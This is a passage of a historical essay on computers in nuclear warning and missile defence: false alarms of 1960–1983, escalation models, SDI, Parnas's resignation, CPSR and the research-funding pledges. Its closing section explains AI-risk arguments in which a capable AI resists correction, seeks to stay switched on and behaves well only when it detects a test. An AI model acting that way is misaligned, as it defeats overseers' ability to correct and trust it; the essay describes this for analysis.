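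A missile shield designed to hit missiles as they rose would have even less time. Borning estimated that it would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, because its weapons would need some of the boost phase to reach their targets. If an officer took a minute to get the president on the telephone, 30 seconds would remain to explain the evidence and hear the answer. This was why DARPA's planners had expected missile defence to rely almost entirely on automated systems.

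| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes |
| Flight of a Pershing II to a Soviet target | 12 minutes or less |
| Warning of a submarine attack on Washington | 10 minutes or less |
| False alarm of November 1979 | 6 minutes |
| False alarm of 3 June 1980, until cancelled | 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| Time for a shield to act against rising missiles | About 90 seconds |

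*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay on computers and nuclear weapons, argues against giving computers a task just because people are too slow to do it. People who know little about computers can easily believe that a machine will succeed where no person could. But a lack of time for people to act doesn't show that a computer could do the job reliably, and the essay argues that no existing computer could.

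### Three false alarms

The moonrise alarm that Smith used to show the limits of proofs came on 5 October 1960. The warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. By the usual account, the senior officer on duty asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was and learned that he was at a United Nations meeting in New York, so an attack that day made little sense. CPSR thought machines lacked this kind of background knowledge.

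The alarm of 9 November 1979 began when someone mistakenly loaded a test tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer connected to the live warning system. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* calls the routing of this data to the main warning centres inexplicable. Ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. Senior officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of three levels of alert discussion, and checked the warning sensors, which had detected no missiles.

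At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the screens cleared. The screens then showed intercontinental missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines so they could escape before warheads hit their bases. Land-based missile crews went on higher alert, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii.

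The officers who conferred doubted the warning because NORAD itself saw nothing, the command posts were receiving different information, and the reported launches followed no logical pattern. The officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would return. It did on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Engineers traced the fault to one chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When the chip failed, it replaced the zero with random digits. The designers had not included any standard check for corrupted messages. The simplest check adds one bit that records whether the message contains an odd or even number of ones, and even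 that would have caught about half of such random errors. Stronger checks would have caught nearly all.

The activist Virginia Schaefer thought such errors had come dangerously close to starting a war. In *‘Launch On Warning’*, her article in the magazine *Science for the People*, she also objected that launch on warning would reduce the president's part to answering yes or no. Borning was less alarmed by the incidents themselves. Like most people who had reviewed them, he thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles. Nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of conference, which would bring in the president.

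He credited the officers' judgement and the minutes they had to use it. He also pointed to NORAD's rule that a second, independent kind of sensor must confirm an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites and the radars each produce one serious false alarm a year, at random, lasting six minutes. The two would overlap about once in 44,000 years. But if a shared fault, such as a bad chip in a computer that handles both sets of data, sets off both alarms once in 1,000 years, nearly all the double alarms will come from that fault. A second sensor therefore helps only to the extent that the two systems are separate.

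Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in similar ways, but they had. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The incident became public only in the 1990s. It supports Borning's view that human judgement is valuable, but it is less reassuring about the system, since another officer might have believed the report.

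### How two working systems can escalate

The chip's failure on 3 June set off precautions that the Soviet Union could probably have seen. American crews started the bombers' engines to protect the aircraft from an attack, but to the Soviets this might have looked like preparation to launch one. Soviet commanders could have raised their own readiness as a precaution, and American sensors could then have picked that up as further evidence of an attack.

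A small model shows when this would get out of hand. Suppose each side responds to a rise in the other's readiness by raising its own by k times as much. A false alarm raises American readiness by 1 unit, the Soviet Union responds with k, the United States responds to that with k × k, and so on. If k is 0.5, each step is half the one before and the total rise on both sides levels off:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 2

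If k is 1.2, each response is 1.2 times the size of the one before, and the tenth is about six times the size of the original false alarm (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). This can happen even if both sides follow their rules correctly and no equipment malfunctions after the first mistake. Correcting the original error may no longer help, because by then each side is reacting to things the other has actually done.

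Real forces do not respond in fixed proportions, and leaders can decide to stop responding. But the model shows why Borning treated the two countries' forces as a single system. In calm times, he expected human checks to absorb one error or even a few, which corresponds to a low k. In a crisis, officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning and quicker to respond to the other side's moves.

Unrelated events could also look like parts of a plan. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together these might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet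 Union. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

The evidence that false alarms could lead to war this way is suggestive but not strong. Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness after the alarm of 3 June 1980. When a reporter asked about the danger of escalating responses, an assistant defence secretary, Thomas Ross, said he would "duck that question". Borning's main historical parallel was the summer of 1914, when the European powers' mobilisations set one another off, but those took days. Nobody has observed two modern warning systems on high alert at the same time, and it would be irresponsible to test this.

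Borning worried most about a combination of an international crisis, alerts that reinforced each other, and some failure of design, equipment or people. He thought an isolated computer or operator error was probably not a primary risk. He considered technical improvements worthwhile, and noted that some of NORAD's computers dated from the 1960s. But he concluded that no series of improvements could ensure that the systems would always work correctly, so the solution had to be political.

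### A Senate hearing and a lawsuit

In April 1984, senators asked about the removal of human decisions at the hearing where Robert Cooper told Joseph Biden that technology might keep a president from making a mistake. The *Los Angeles Times* report that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted describes what led up to this remark. Cooper appeared with George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, and General Abrahamson. The panel acknowledged that destroying missiles in the boost phase might require acting too fast for the White House to decide, and might even require a computer to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts suggested running R2-D2, a robot from the *Star Wars* films, for president. He asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. Keyworth said he had not.

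The panel's admission is stronger evidence for CPSR's case than Cooper's better-known remark. It came from the programme's own officials, and it followed from the length of the boost phase, not from enthusiasm for computers.

Clifford Johnson, a Californian with experience of computers, sued Defense Secretary Weinberger for a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the complaint in July 1984, and his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued the appeal a year later. The Ninth Circuit transcript, *Clifford Johnson, Plaintiff-Appellant v. Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-Appellee* (1985), records her two constitutional arguments. The first was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch on warning in peacetime would start a nuclear war before Congress could act. The second was that the policy handed the president's power to wage war to a computer. She said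 Congress could cure the first defect by giving its approval, but not the second.

John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", a notorious ruling in favour of slavery. He argued that the Constitution left military and diplomatic affairs to the president and Congress, and that Congress approved any such capability by paying for it. One judge replied that paying for something is not the same as approving it. Another remarked that every machine is fallible, including cars.

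Johnson pursued the claim in a further suit, which a district court dismissed as a political question unsuited to judges. In 1988 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Judge Beezer wrote in *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee* (1988) that Johnson lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff in an American court must show a definite personal injury that the defendant caused and the court could probably remedy. Beezer found that the effects of nuclear strategy were too speculative and that everyone shared the alleged danger equally. Johnson's knowledge of computers did not count as an injury, so it did not give him standing.

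The ruling did not address the technical claims. No court heard evidence on how often the warning computers failed or whether the United States planned to launch on warning. The judges suggested taking such complaints to the elected branches.

### The case for automation

Supporters of automation could point out that people cause accidents too. The alarm of November 1979 began when someone connected a test to the live system. Having time to think does not guarantee good judgement either. In 1983 a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace and flew there for more than two hours before a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing everyone on board. Borning treated this as a sign of trouble in the Soviet command system. It also counts against simply trusting human control, because the people making the decisions had far longer than a missile attack would allow.

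Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on defence, proposed a system that used automation to limit the damage from mistakes. The United States would prepare it for use if its submarines became vulnerable. When signals from satellites indicated a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would take off unarmed. Officials would have settled the next steps in advance, so the national leadership would only have to judge whether the attack was real. A coded command could then arm the missiles in flight. If the alarm proved false, nobody would send the command, and most of the American missiles would still be in their silos.

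Garwin also calculated the chance that lightning or electrical noise would imitate the launch code. The code would have 20 digits, so there are 10^20 possibilities. If 1,000 random signals arrived every minute, or about 5.3 × 10^8 a year, a match would take on average

10^20 / (5.3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 years

or some 190 billion years. Borning accepted the calculation but considered it misleading, because it covered only one of the ways the system could fail. If satellites wrongly reported an attack and the leadership believed them, the correct code would go out. Garwin's plan also gave up confirmation by radar to save time. And the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles approaching with no means of knowing that they were unarmed.

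Borning's objections are convincing on these points, though they don't show that automation always makes matters worse. He praised the cryptographic locks on American weapons, which automatically prevent unauthorised launches, as an improvement. The locks stop a weapon from firing until a person approves, whereas an automatic retaliation system fires unless a person intervenes in time.

A government that would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile might reasonably let one fire a missile-defence interceptor, because an interceptor fired at a false target destroys no city. Johnson's lawyer accepted this distinction and, when a judge asked about anti-missile weapons, including Star Wars, said they fell outside the suit. Borning agreed that activating a shield by mistake would not in itself be as serious as firing a nuclear missile.

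He gave two reasons why it might still be dangerous. First, some of the proposed weapons used nuclear explosions to power X-ray lasers, and submarines would launch others on missiles, so an opponent could mistake them for an attack. Second, the shield would be connected to the rest of the American forces, whose commanders might go on alert when it fired. A shield without such weapons would avoid the first danger, but the second applies to any shield that a nuclear power operates alongside its missiles, and it is hardest to dismiss during a crisis.

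Another answer to the loss of human control was for people to decide earlier. The Eastport Group wanted political leaders to release the weapons before computers chose the targets. Abrahamson told Congress that important parts of the system might come under automatic control only during a crisis, and that this would make an accident in peacetime much less likely. Borning replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for an accidental activation. He made the same criticism of launch on warning, because he thought a government would almost certainly switch it on only when tension was high.

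Arming the shield in advance would be a human decision, and it would spare the country from living permanently under an automatic system. But the president would make that decision before any missile appeared, knowing only that war had become more likely. Nobody would have time to check whether a particular alarm was real, and such checks had stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Blair suggested that the United States instead wait 24 hours after a Soviet attack before retaliating. Leaders would have plenty of time to be sure the attack was real, provided that they and their communications survived. Experts doubted that the existing command system could last that long.

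### Human control since 2024

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and jointly affirmed for the first time the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Johnson had sought a court's backing for the same principle. Biden had been one of the senators who questioned Cooper forty years earlier. The joint statement is not a treaty and includes no means of checking that either country complies.

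It also does not specify how much time or information the human must have. A president who has six minutes to approve a launch, based on information that computers have assembled, is formally in control. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* goes further and argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because engineers have no way to assure its safety. It also proposes replacing software with simpler hardware wherever the hardware is easier to verify, although it says the Pentagon is unlikely to give up complexity.

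The American-Chinese statement does not cover conventional interceptors. The operators of Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors would face much the same deadline that Cooper's panel described in 1984. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required senior officials to review most such weapons before development, but exempted certain human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or very large attacks.

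On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting broader rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

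## Whether to argue on technical or political grounds

Forty years ago, CPSR's members disagreed over whether computer scientists should argue about weapons on political grounds or keep to what they knew about computers. Diplomats are now negotiating over autonomous weapons as a political question.

Finn and DuPont trace the disagreement to 1982, before the group had registered. Lucy Suchman often led the internal discussions, which were sometimes about whether CPSR should call militarised computing wrong or only say that it would not work. Brian Smith strongly preferred technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing. That August, a few members discussed why Physicians for Social Responsibility had been so effective, and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends.

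Finn and DuPont describe CPSR's article against Strategic Computing, like its other early documents, as a moral argument resting on technical expertise. Computer scientists had special knowledge only of the technical premise, that artificial intelligence may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. Smith's approach was in effect to put CPSR's authority behind that premise and trust the audience to supply the moral one, that nobody should leave a potentially devastating decision to such a system, which few people would dispute. Suchman raised the question of what CPSR would have left to say about a weapon that worked exactly as its makers intended.

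In practice the members divided the subject by audience. Suchman and John Larson wrote in the first newsletter that local meetings were a place to discuss the morality of technologies designed for global war. In public, members were to comment specifically on the part computers played in nuclear weapons and strategy. The group kept to this less strictly in its general statement, where it deplored the use of members' skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril", a judgement about defence policy. Smith himself also went beyond computing when he ended his paper on the limits of correctness by recommending treaties. He and Suchman seem to have differed mainly over what CPSR should say in public, and much less over whether the weapons were dangerous.

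### Parnas on professional duty

David Parnas presented his resignation as apolitical. He had worked on weapons for years, and he told SDIO that his conclusions came from the nature of the software. But an adviser with only technical objections could have stayed on the panel, written a dissent and collected $1,000 a day. Parnas needed a further reason to resign and explain his decision to the newspapers.

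Parnas's article for German computer scientists was subtitled a view of professional responsibility, and an article he wrote in English called SDI a violation of that responsibility. He argued that professionals answer for their own actions and cannot leave moral decisions to an employer. They have to ask whether a task benefits society, and whether they are solving the real problem or just keeping a supervisor happy. In his view, engineers who conclude that a job cannot be done should say so and refuse the money. If their client keeps promising the result to the public, they should also tell the public that it cannot be done.

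This duty doesn't require anyone to oppose weapons. An engineer who wants a missile shield has good reason to object when the government pays for one that nobody could trust. However, Parnas's rule only tells engineers what to do once they have reached a conclusion about the software, so someone who sincerely thought it feasible could follow the rule and keep working on it. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel Parnas had left, took the opposing side in *SDI: Two Views of Professional Responsibility*.

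Parnas thought many of his colleagues were not following it. In his 1987 interview with *Peace Magazine*, he described scientists who knew that the shield Reagan had promised wasn't real but told him that SDI was good for their laboratory. Old friends had written to him suggesting that any way of getting more money for research was legitimate. These are his own accounts of private conversations and letters, and he was angry, but they explain why he made so much of refusing the money.

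By the time of the interview he was arguing politics openly. He called nuclear weapons immoral because they inevitably harm innocent people, and he wanted Canadians to put the arms race above every other issue when they voted. He was impatient with the peace movement, whose members he thought mostly talked to each other. If 60,000 people march in Vancouver, he said, you start with 60,000 people and end with 60,000. He thought they would do better to spend the day talking to people who never go on marches.

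Parnas's curriculum vitae lists CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award in 1987 and the presidency of Science for Peace from 1990 to 1993. By his own account, these politics came after his resignation. He said SDI was so ridiculous in its claims that it had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself".

### Military money in the universities

A consultant with a professor's salary could give up SDI money fairly easily, but a university department might not be able to. Terry Winograd, who had belonged to an earlier antiwar group called Computer People for Peace, wrote about military funding in 1984 and again in 1987, in a Stanford report on Strategic Computing and the universities. The report aimed to identify the conditions attached to the Pentagon's money and to suggest how universities could loosen them.

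Academic computer science had only recently come to depend on military money. In 1976 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, paid for 69 per cent of basic academic research in the field. By 1985 its share had fallen to about 31 per cent, well below the Pentagon's. Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also counted applied research and concluded in *Military direction of academic CS research* that military agencies now directed most academic work in the field. An article published by the Context Institute estimated that the Pentagon funded about two-thirds of all American computer science research. At departments such as those at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, it could supply up to 90 per cent of the budget. The same article described a shift from basic research, which had many commercial uses, to work on specific military requirements.

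A department that gets nine-tenths of its money from one funder cannot easily turn down a project it dislikes. Defenders of DARPA fairly replied that its money had already produced much of the civilian field, including the network that Severo Ornstein helped to build. But the complaint was about who chooses what a discipline studies, and it would stand even if every resulting machine worked perfectly. Computer scientists could make this political objection from direct experience, because they wrote the grant applications.

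### The pledges to refuse SDI money

SDIO's office for innovative science began recruiting university researchers in the spring of 1985. It received about 3,000 inquiries and described the academic reaction as "immediate and overwhelming". But many academics resented being counted as supporters. In mid-June David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge at Cornell not to seek or accept SDI funds. Faculty at the University of Illinois had a similar pledge, and the organisers later merged the two.

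Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a teaching case on research ethics, reprints the full text of the merged version. Its signers made four main claims:

- A defence reliable enough to protect the American population was not technically feasible.
- A more limited defence would escalate the arms race, by encouraging both more offensive weapons and a competition in defensive ones.
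- SDI money was likelier than other money to bring secrecy and legal restrictions into universities.
- Researchers who took it would lend their institution's name to the programme, whatever they thought of it themselves.

The signers thus objected to either kind of shield the Pentagon might build. Much of the Eastport Group's defence of an imperfect shield does not answer their objection, because they had already granted that a limited defence might be possible and opposed it anyway. But their position required them to predict how the Soviet Union would respond, and a physics degree gave them no particular expertise in that.

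The claim that scientists would be lending their names to SDI was a reply to colleagues who saw the program as one more source of grants. David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, told Physics Today that every application would implicitly tell Congress that scientists endorsed the program, and that no disclaimer could undo this. SDIO's boast about the academic reaction suggests he was right about how officials would use the applications.

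The pledge spread quickly. By October it had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that on 13 May 1986 the organisers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. They had majorities in 59 physics departments.

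Some computer scientists wrote their own version, which Thompson circulated among his colleagues at Berkeley late in 1985. Eight people signed, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, two of the leading theorists in the field. The text, preserved as *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, calls SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise", combining the two kinds of objection that CPSR had tried to keep for different audiences. The signers refused money only from SDIO and not from DARPA, on which computer science depended far more heavily, so the statement did not address the wider problem that Thompson had documented.

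Scientists in government and industrial laboratories seldom controlled where their funding came from, and for some of them a pledge might have meant promising to resign. They wrote to Congress instead. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), whose sponsors included Ken Thompson, co-author of the Unix operating system, asked Congress to hold SDI to a scale suited to exploratory research. Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on a set of resolutions, nearly twice the usual turnout for its elections, and that 57 per cent backed one refusing to lend SDI any support.

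Some critics of the boycott disliked SDI themselves. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run DARPA, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or putting pressure on colleagues. His worry was reasonable, because the pledge encouraged others to join, and a graduate student whose professors had nearly all signed might have found it awkward to take SDI money.

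Pressure came from the Pentagon too. At his confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, the undersecretary of defence, said he was not particularly interested in sending the department's money, even for basic research, to places where someone spoke out against its aims.

The pledge probably deprived SDI of little. Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's manager, pointed out that very little SDI research was basic research, and believed that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. Physics Today observed that SDIO and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics even as the signatures accumulated. Many signers probably would never have applied for SDI money anyway.

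The pledge signatures also do not measure opinion across the profession. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. It seems the typical physicist wanted somebody to do the research but did not want the shield deployed. The pledge did, however, make it very hard for SDIO to claim that scientists were united behind SDI.

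In 2026 Anthropic tried to set a limit as a company, as the signers of 1985 had tried to do as a profession. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic had more to bargain with than the scientists who refused SDI money, because it had a finished product that the Pentagon wanted, while they could withhold only their own work,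 and SDIO could buy similar work elsewhere. But Anthropic was only one supplier, and its competitors were free to offer other terms.

### What the technical argument gained and what it cost

Arguing about feasibility let the critics recruit people who did not object to the armed forces. In the survey of physicists, 47 per cent approved of Reagan's general performance, and more approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber. Yet the same physicists opposed SDI by nearly two to one. Few of them would have joined a campaign against military research as such, and neither would Parnas, at least in 1985.

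Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR had authority because its members were willing to question the quality of their own field's products, sometimes risking contracts or jobs. In 1984 the trade magazine *Computing* called CPSR the most interesting and fastest-growing organisation of its kind.

Arguing on technical grounds implied that reliable weapons would be acceptable. Someone persuaded only by Parnas's argument has no reason to oppose a small missile defence that passes realistic tests, or an autonomous vehicle that reliably kills the people its commander targets. CPSR's leaders did object that reliable weapons would feed the arms race, but they gave this objection only a few sentences. Outsiders could not have guessed from the published articles how much the group discussed the morality of the work in its private meetings.

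Opponents could also accuse the critics of presenting their politics as science. John McCarthy had been needling CPSR for some time. In December 1984, in a note headed *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), he proposed founding an organisation with that name, as if none existed. Its members would look for ways computers could improve society, such as databases to expose forged medical and legal credentials. The note reads like a joke at CPSR's expense, but it has a serious point, since a profession can also be irresponsible by failing to do good that it could do.

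McCarthy's drafts from the next summer were blunter. He accused the scientists who opposed SDI of "speaking beyond their competence" to support a cause, and complained of confusion between the programme's scientific merit and its political desirability. That August he wrote that there might be a controversy among computer scientists, "but it's not about computer science".

McCarthy had a point about some of the critics. When people call a project both impossible and wicked, a listener may fairly wonder which conclusion they reached first. But a political motive doesn't make an argument false, and McCarthy's side had political motives too. One draft described SDI as an effort "to end Mutually Assured Destruction", the policy of deterring attack by threatening to destroy the attacker in return, and the same file contains an editing note to delete the phrase. Evidently he too thought a statement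 would carry more weight if it seemed to come from scientists with no stake in the outcome.

Thomsen doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between scientific and political opinions, but warns that the public may lose faith in technical advice if scientists let the difference blur. He would not limit signing the pledge to weapons experts, but would expect signers to have read several papers or attended several seminars, and to have considered more than one perspective. That seems about right. It would also have helped if the signers had marked which of their claims rested on expertise, because the pledge stated its technical claim and its forecast about the arms race in consecutive sentences and with equal confidence.

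### Why physicists agreed more easily

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computing and missile defence, explains the limits of the technical argument differently. In *Speaking as scientists* she compares the physicists with the computer professionals. She finds that physicists could reach a measure of consensus because they could describe Star Wars in terms of simple systems that obey fundamental laws. Computer professionals were discussing complex systems and how people produce them. Their arguments stayed divided between theory and practice, and they never settled the matter to the same degree.

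An example from optics shows the advantage the physicists had. A laser beam spreads as it travels. With a wavelength of one micrometre and a perfect mirror ten metres across, the bright central spot at a distance of 3,000 kilometres is about

2.44 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,000,000 / 10 ≈ 0.73 metres

wide. A physicist who adores Reagan gets the same answer as one who can't stand him. Nobody could do a comparable calculation for 10 million lines of code. McCarthy kept asking which law of computer science forbade the program, and Parnas, who had never claimed there was one, kept replying with what he had learned from building software. Both were eminent, and a senator had no simple way to choose between them.

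Slayton thinks computer experts had gained standing since the earlier American debate about missile defence in the 1960s. In a talk that Kanakia reports in *Who Speaks for Science?*, Slayton said opponents in that debate could easily dismiss the experts' warnings as pessimism. By the 1980s the experts had more status as scientists and sat on more of the Pentagon's panels, so when Parnas left one of those panels, his reasons reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

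Her paper on the boycott, *Discursive Choices*, adds that scientists' ways of speaking both helped and limited them. They crossed the boundary between science and politics to challenge military research on campus, but in a way that kept their identities in line with existing institutions.

Finn and DuPont give a more moral account, in which early CPSR mattered because well-placed experts spoke against their own interests, using technical arguments to do so. They consider the approach successful because membership grew throughout the period. They also see a danger in it, because professionals who "know best" were already becoming technocrats, by which they mean experts who exercise political power on the basis of their knowledge. Slayton describes nearly the opposite problem, that computer experts could not agree well enough among themselves to settle a public question.

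The two accounts are compatible in Parnas's case. People listened to him because he had sat on the panel and worked on weapons, as Slayton's explanation would predict, and also because he had given up the money. Slayton applies a stricter test to the campaign's influence, though. Growing membership shows that CPSR was attracting computer professionals who were already worried, but not that it changed anyone else's mind.

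### The effect on Congress and the profession

Scientists had organised against SDI before Parnas resigned. On 30 May 1985 the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that more than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences had called for a total ban on testing and deploying weapons in space. Jacky published an article on the software problem in *The Atlantic* that June, and believes it was the first on the subject in a popular magazine. Two years later the American Physical Society produced the most authoritative criticism. Its 17-member panel included five people from American weapons laboratories and received classified briefings from SDIO. According to Computers and People (1987), the panel concluded that critical elements of the system would not be feasible until at least 2000. The panel studied beam weapons, so a member of Congress who voted against SDI in 1987 might not have considered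 software at all.

Congress had also cut the Pentagon's fiscal 1985 request for the programme by about 21 per cent before either the pledge or the resignation. Critics therefore cannot take credit for later cuts without showing that Congress would otherwise have approved more money.

The clearest sign of influence is that Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether SDI could meet its software requirements, a question that Parnas and CPSR had brought to public attention. But funding continued after the study appeared in 1988, and SDI changed direction only in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. The software critics probably helped legislators understand what they were paying for, but there is little sign that they stopped the funding. They did no better against Strategic Computing, since their opposition had, if anything, improved the programme's standing among officers.

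Public opinion changed little. In January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans polled by CBS News and the *New York Times* said a Star Wars system could work, and 23 per cent said it could not. In November, after the resignation and several months of publicity, the figures were 58 and 27 per cent. Many other events in those ten months may have contributed to the shift.

The campaign had a more lasting effect within computing. In 1987 CPSR began sponsoring a regular conference on the social effects of advanced computing, and it organised the first American conference on participatory design, a Scandinavian practice of involving workers in the design of the systems they will use. CPSR gave computer scientists a place to discuss such questions with colleagues.

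### CPSR after the Cold War

CPSR reached its peak of 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters in 1988–89, just as the danger that had led to its founding began to recede. At its conference in the autumn of 1989, Winograd, by then its president, asked what the group should do next. The leaders were divided between continuing to work on risk and reliability, taking up many causes, and closing down. Foundation grants had dried up, and there was some doubt that CPSR could keep paying its staff. By 1991 it had lost about 1,000 members, nearly a third, though computers mattered more to daily life every year. Most of those who left had presumably joined because they feared nuclear war, even if their public arguments were about software.

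The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990 to defend civil liberties online, rescued CPSR with a gift of $275,000 for work on civil liberties. It was the largest gift CPSR ever received. Mitch Kapor, who had made a fortune from spreadsheet software, was one of EFF's founders, and Steve Wozniak of Apple contributed to the gift. CPSR had taken up the subject almost by chance in the mid-1980s, when Ornstein and Gary Chapman, its executive director, were looking for something different to put in the newsletter.

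Several early members disliked the result. Before a leadership retreat in February 1991, Winograd wrote that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He felt that his own professional knowledge had little to do with it, and suggested splitting CPSR in two. Ornstein agreed that computer expertise did not qualify the group to comment on most of these problems. Suchman observed that people had long called the same changes either "drift" or "development". Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability. He thought it wrong to assume that world events had ended people's interest in how computers were used in critical systems, especially military ones.

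Winograd and Ornstein were in effect defending Smith's old rule that CPSR should speak where its members were experts. Yet the new work was often more effective than the old. When the FBI proposed expanding its national crime database to track people who had not been charged with a crime, CPSR objected on grounds of privacy and reliability. The FBI dropped the tracking plan and publicly credited CPSR's 1988 report. Unlike a missile shield, the database already existed, and people could count its errors. CPSR's Washington office, under the lawyer Marc Rotenberg, was also soon lobbying officials directly, which the group's founding guidelines had largely ruled out.

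Finn and DuPont see a deeper reversal in these years, in which CPSR went from arguing for limits on computing to often arguing for more of it, provided the public shared in the benefits. In his 1989 speech, Winograd urged members to find new ways of using computers to help people everywhere, which is fairly close to what McCarthy had proposed under CPSR's name five years earlier. Other members took the openly political course. *A Computer and Information Technologies Platform*, issued under CPSR's name, states that society already has the technical knowledge to end homelessness and illiteracy, and that deciding what to do with it is "a political problem".

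EFF's money ran out in 1993–94. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg went on to lead. By 1995 CPSR was down to 1,800 members, and it continued with fewer and fewer people until it dissolved in 2013.

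## How close the campaign came to later arguments about AI risk

A year after CPSR dissolved, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made a different danger posed by computers widely known. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue aims its makers had not intended, and might stop them from correcting it. "AI risk" here means this danger, though people also use the term for many others, including unemployment and fraud. A system has an "aim", in this sense, if it tends to choose whatever actions will bring about a particular result, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness.

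A capable machine with almost any aim has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that aim. On this view, a machine with a slightly wrong aim may resist correction even though nobody programmed it to.

CPSR's members would have found the mood of later writing about AI risk familiar, since they too distrusted automated weapons and their own profession's optimism, but their claims were less similar.

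### Five points of contact

Parnas's argument about trust comes closest to later arguments about AI risk. He held that nobody could rely on the missile shield because its first realistic test would be the war itself. Writers on AI risk likewise argue that nobody can safely rehearse the moment when a machine first has the power to overrule its operators, and that a failure then may leave no chance of repair. SDIO could not stage a Soviet attack, whereas an AI company can test its model as often as it likes, and its customers use it all day. But these writers worry that a capable machine could tell a test from a real opportunity, so its good behaviour in the test would reveal little.

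Smith's argument about specifications also has a clear counterpart. The AI researchers Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) gave the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. A car that followed this request literally would endanger everyone on the road. Smith's factoring program, which returned 1 and 14 when its programmer wanted 2 and 7, was also given an incomplete request, but it did not search for an easy answer. A machine that searches thousands of possible plans for the best score is much more likely to find one that satisfies the request and ruins everything the request left out, and better searching makes this worse. Smith thought war was hard to model because an enemy would look for whatever the model omitted, whereas in the AI-risk argument the machine's own search finds the omissions.

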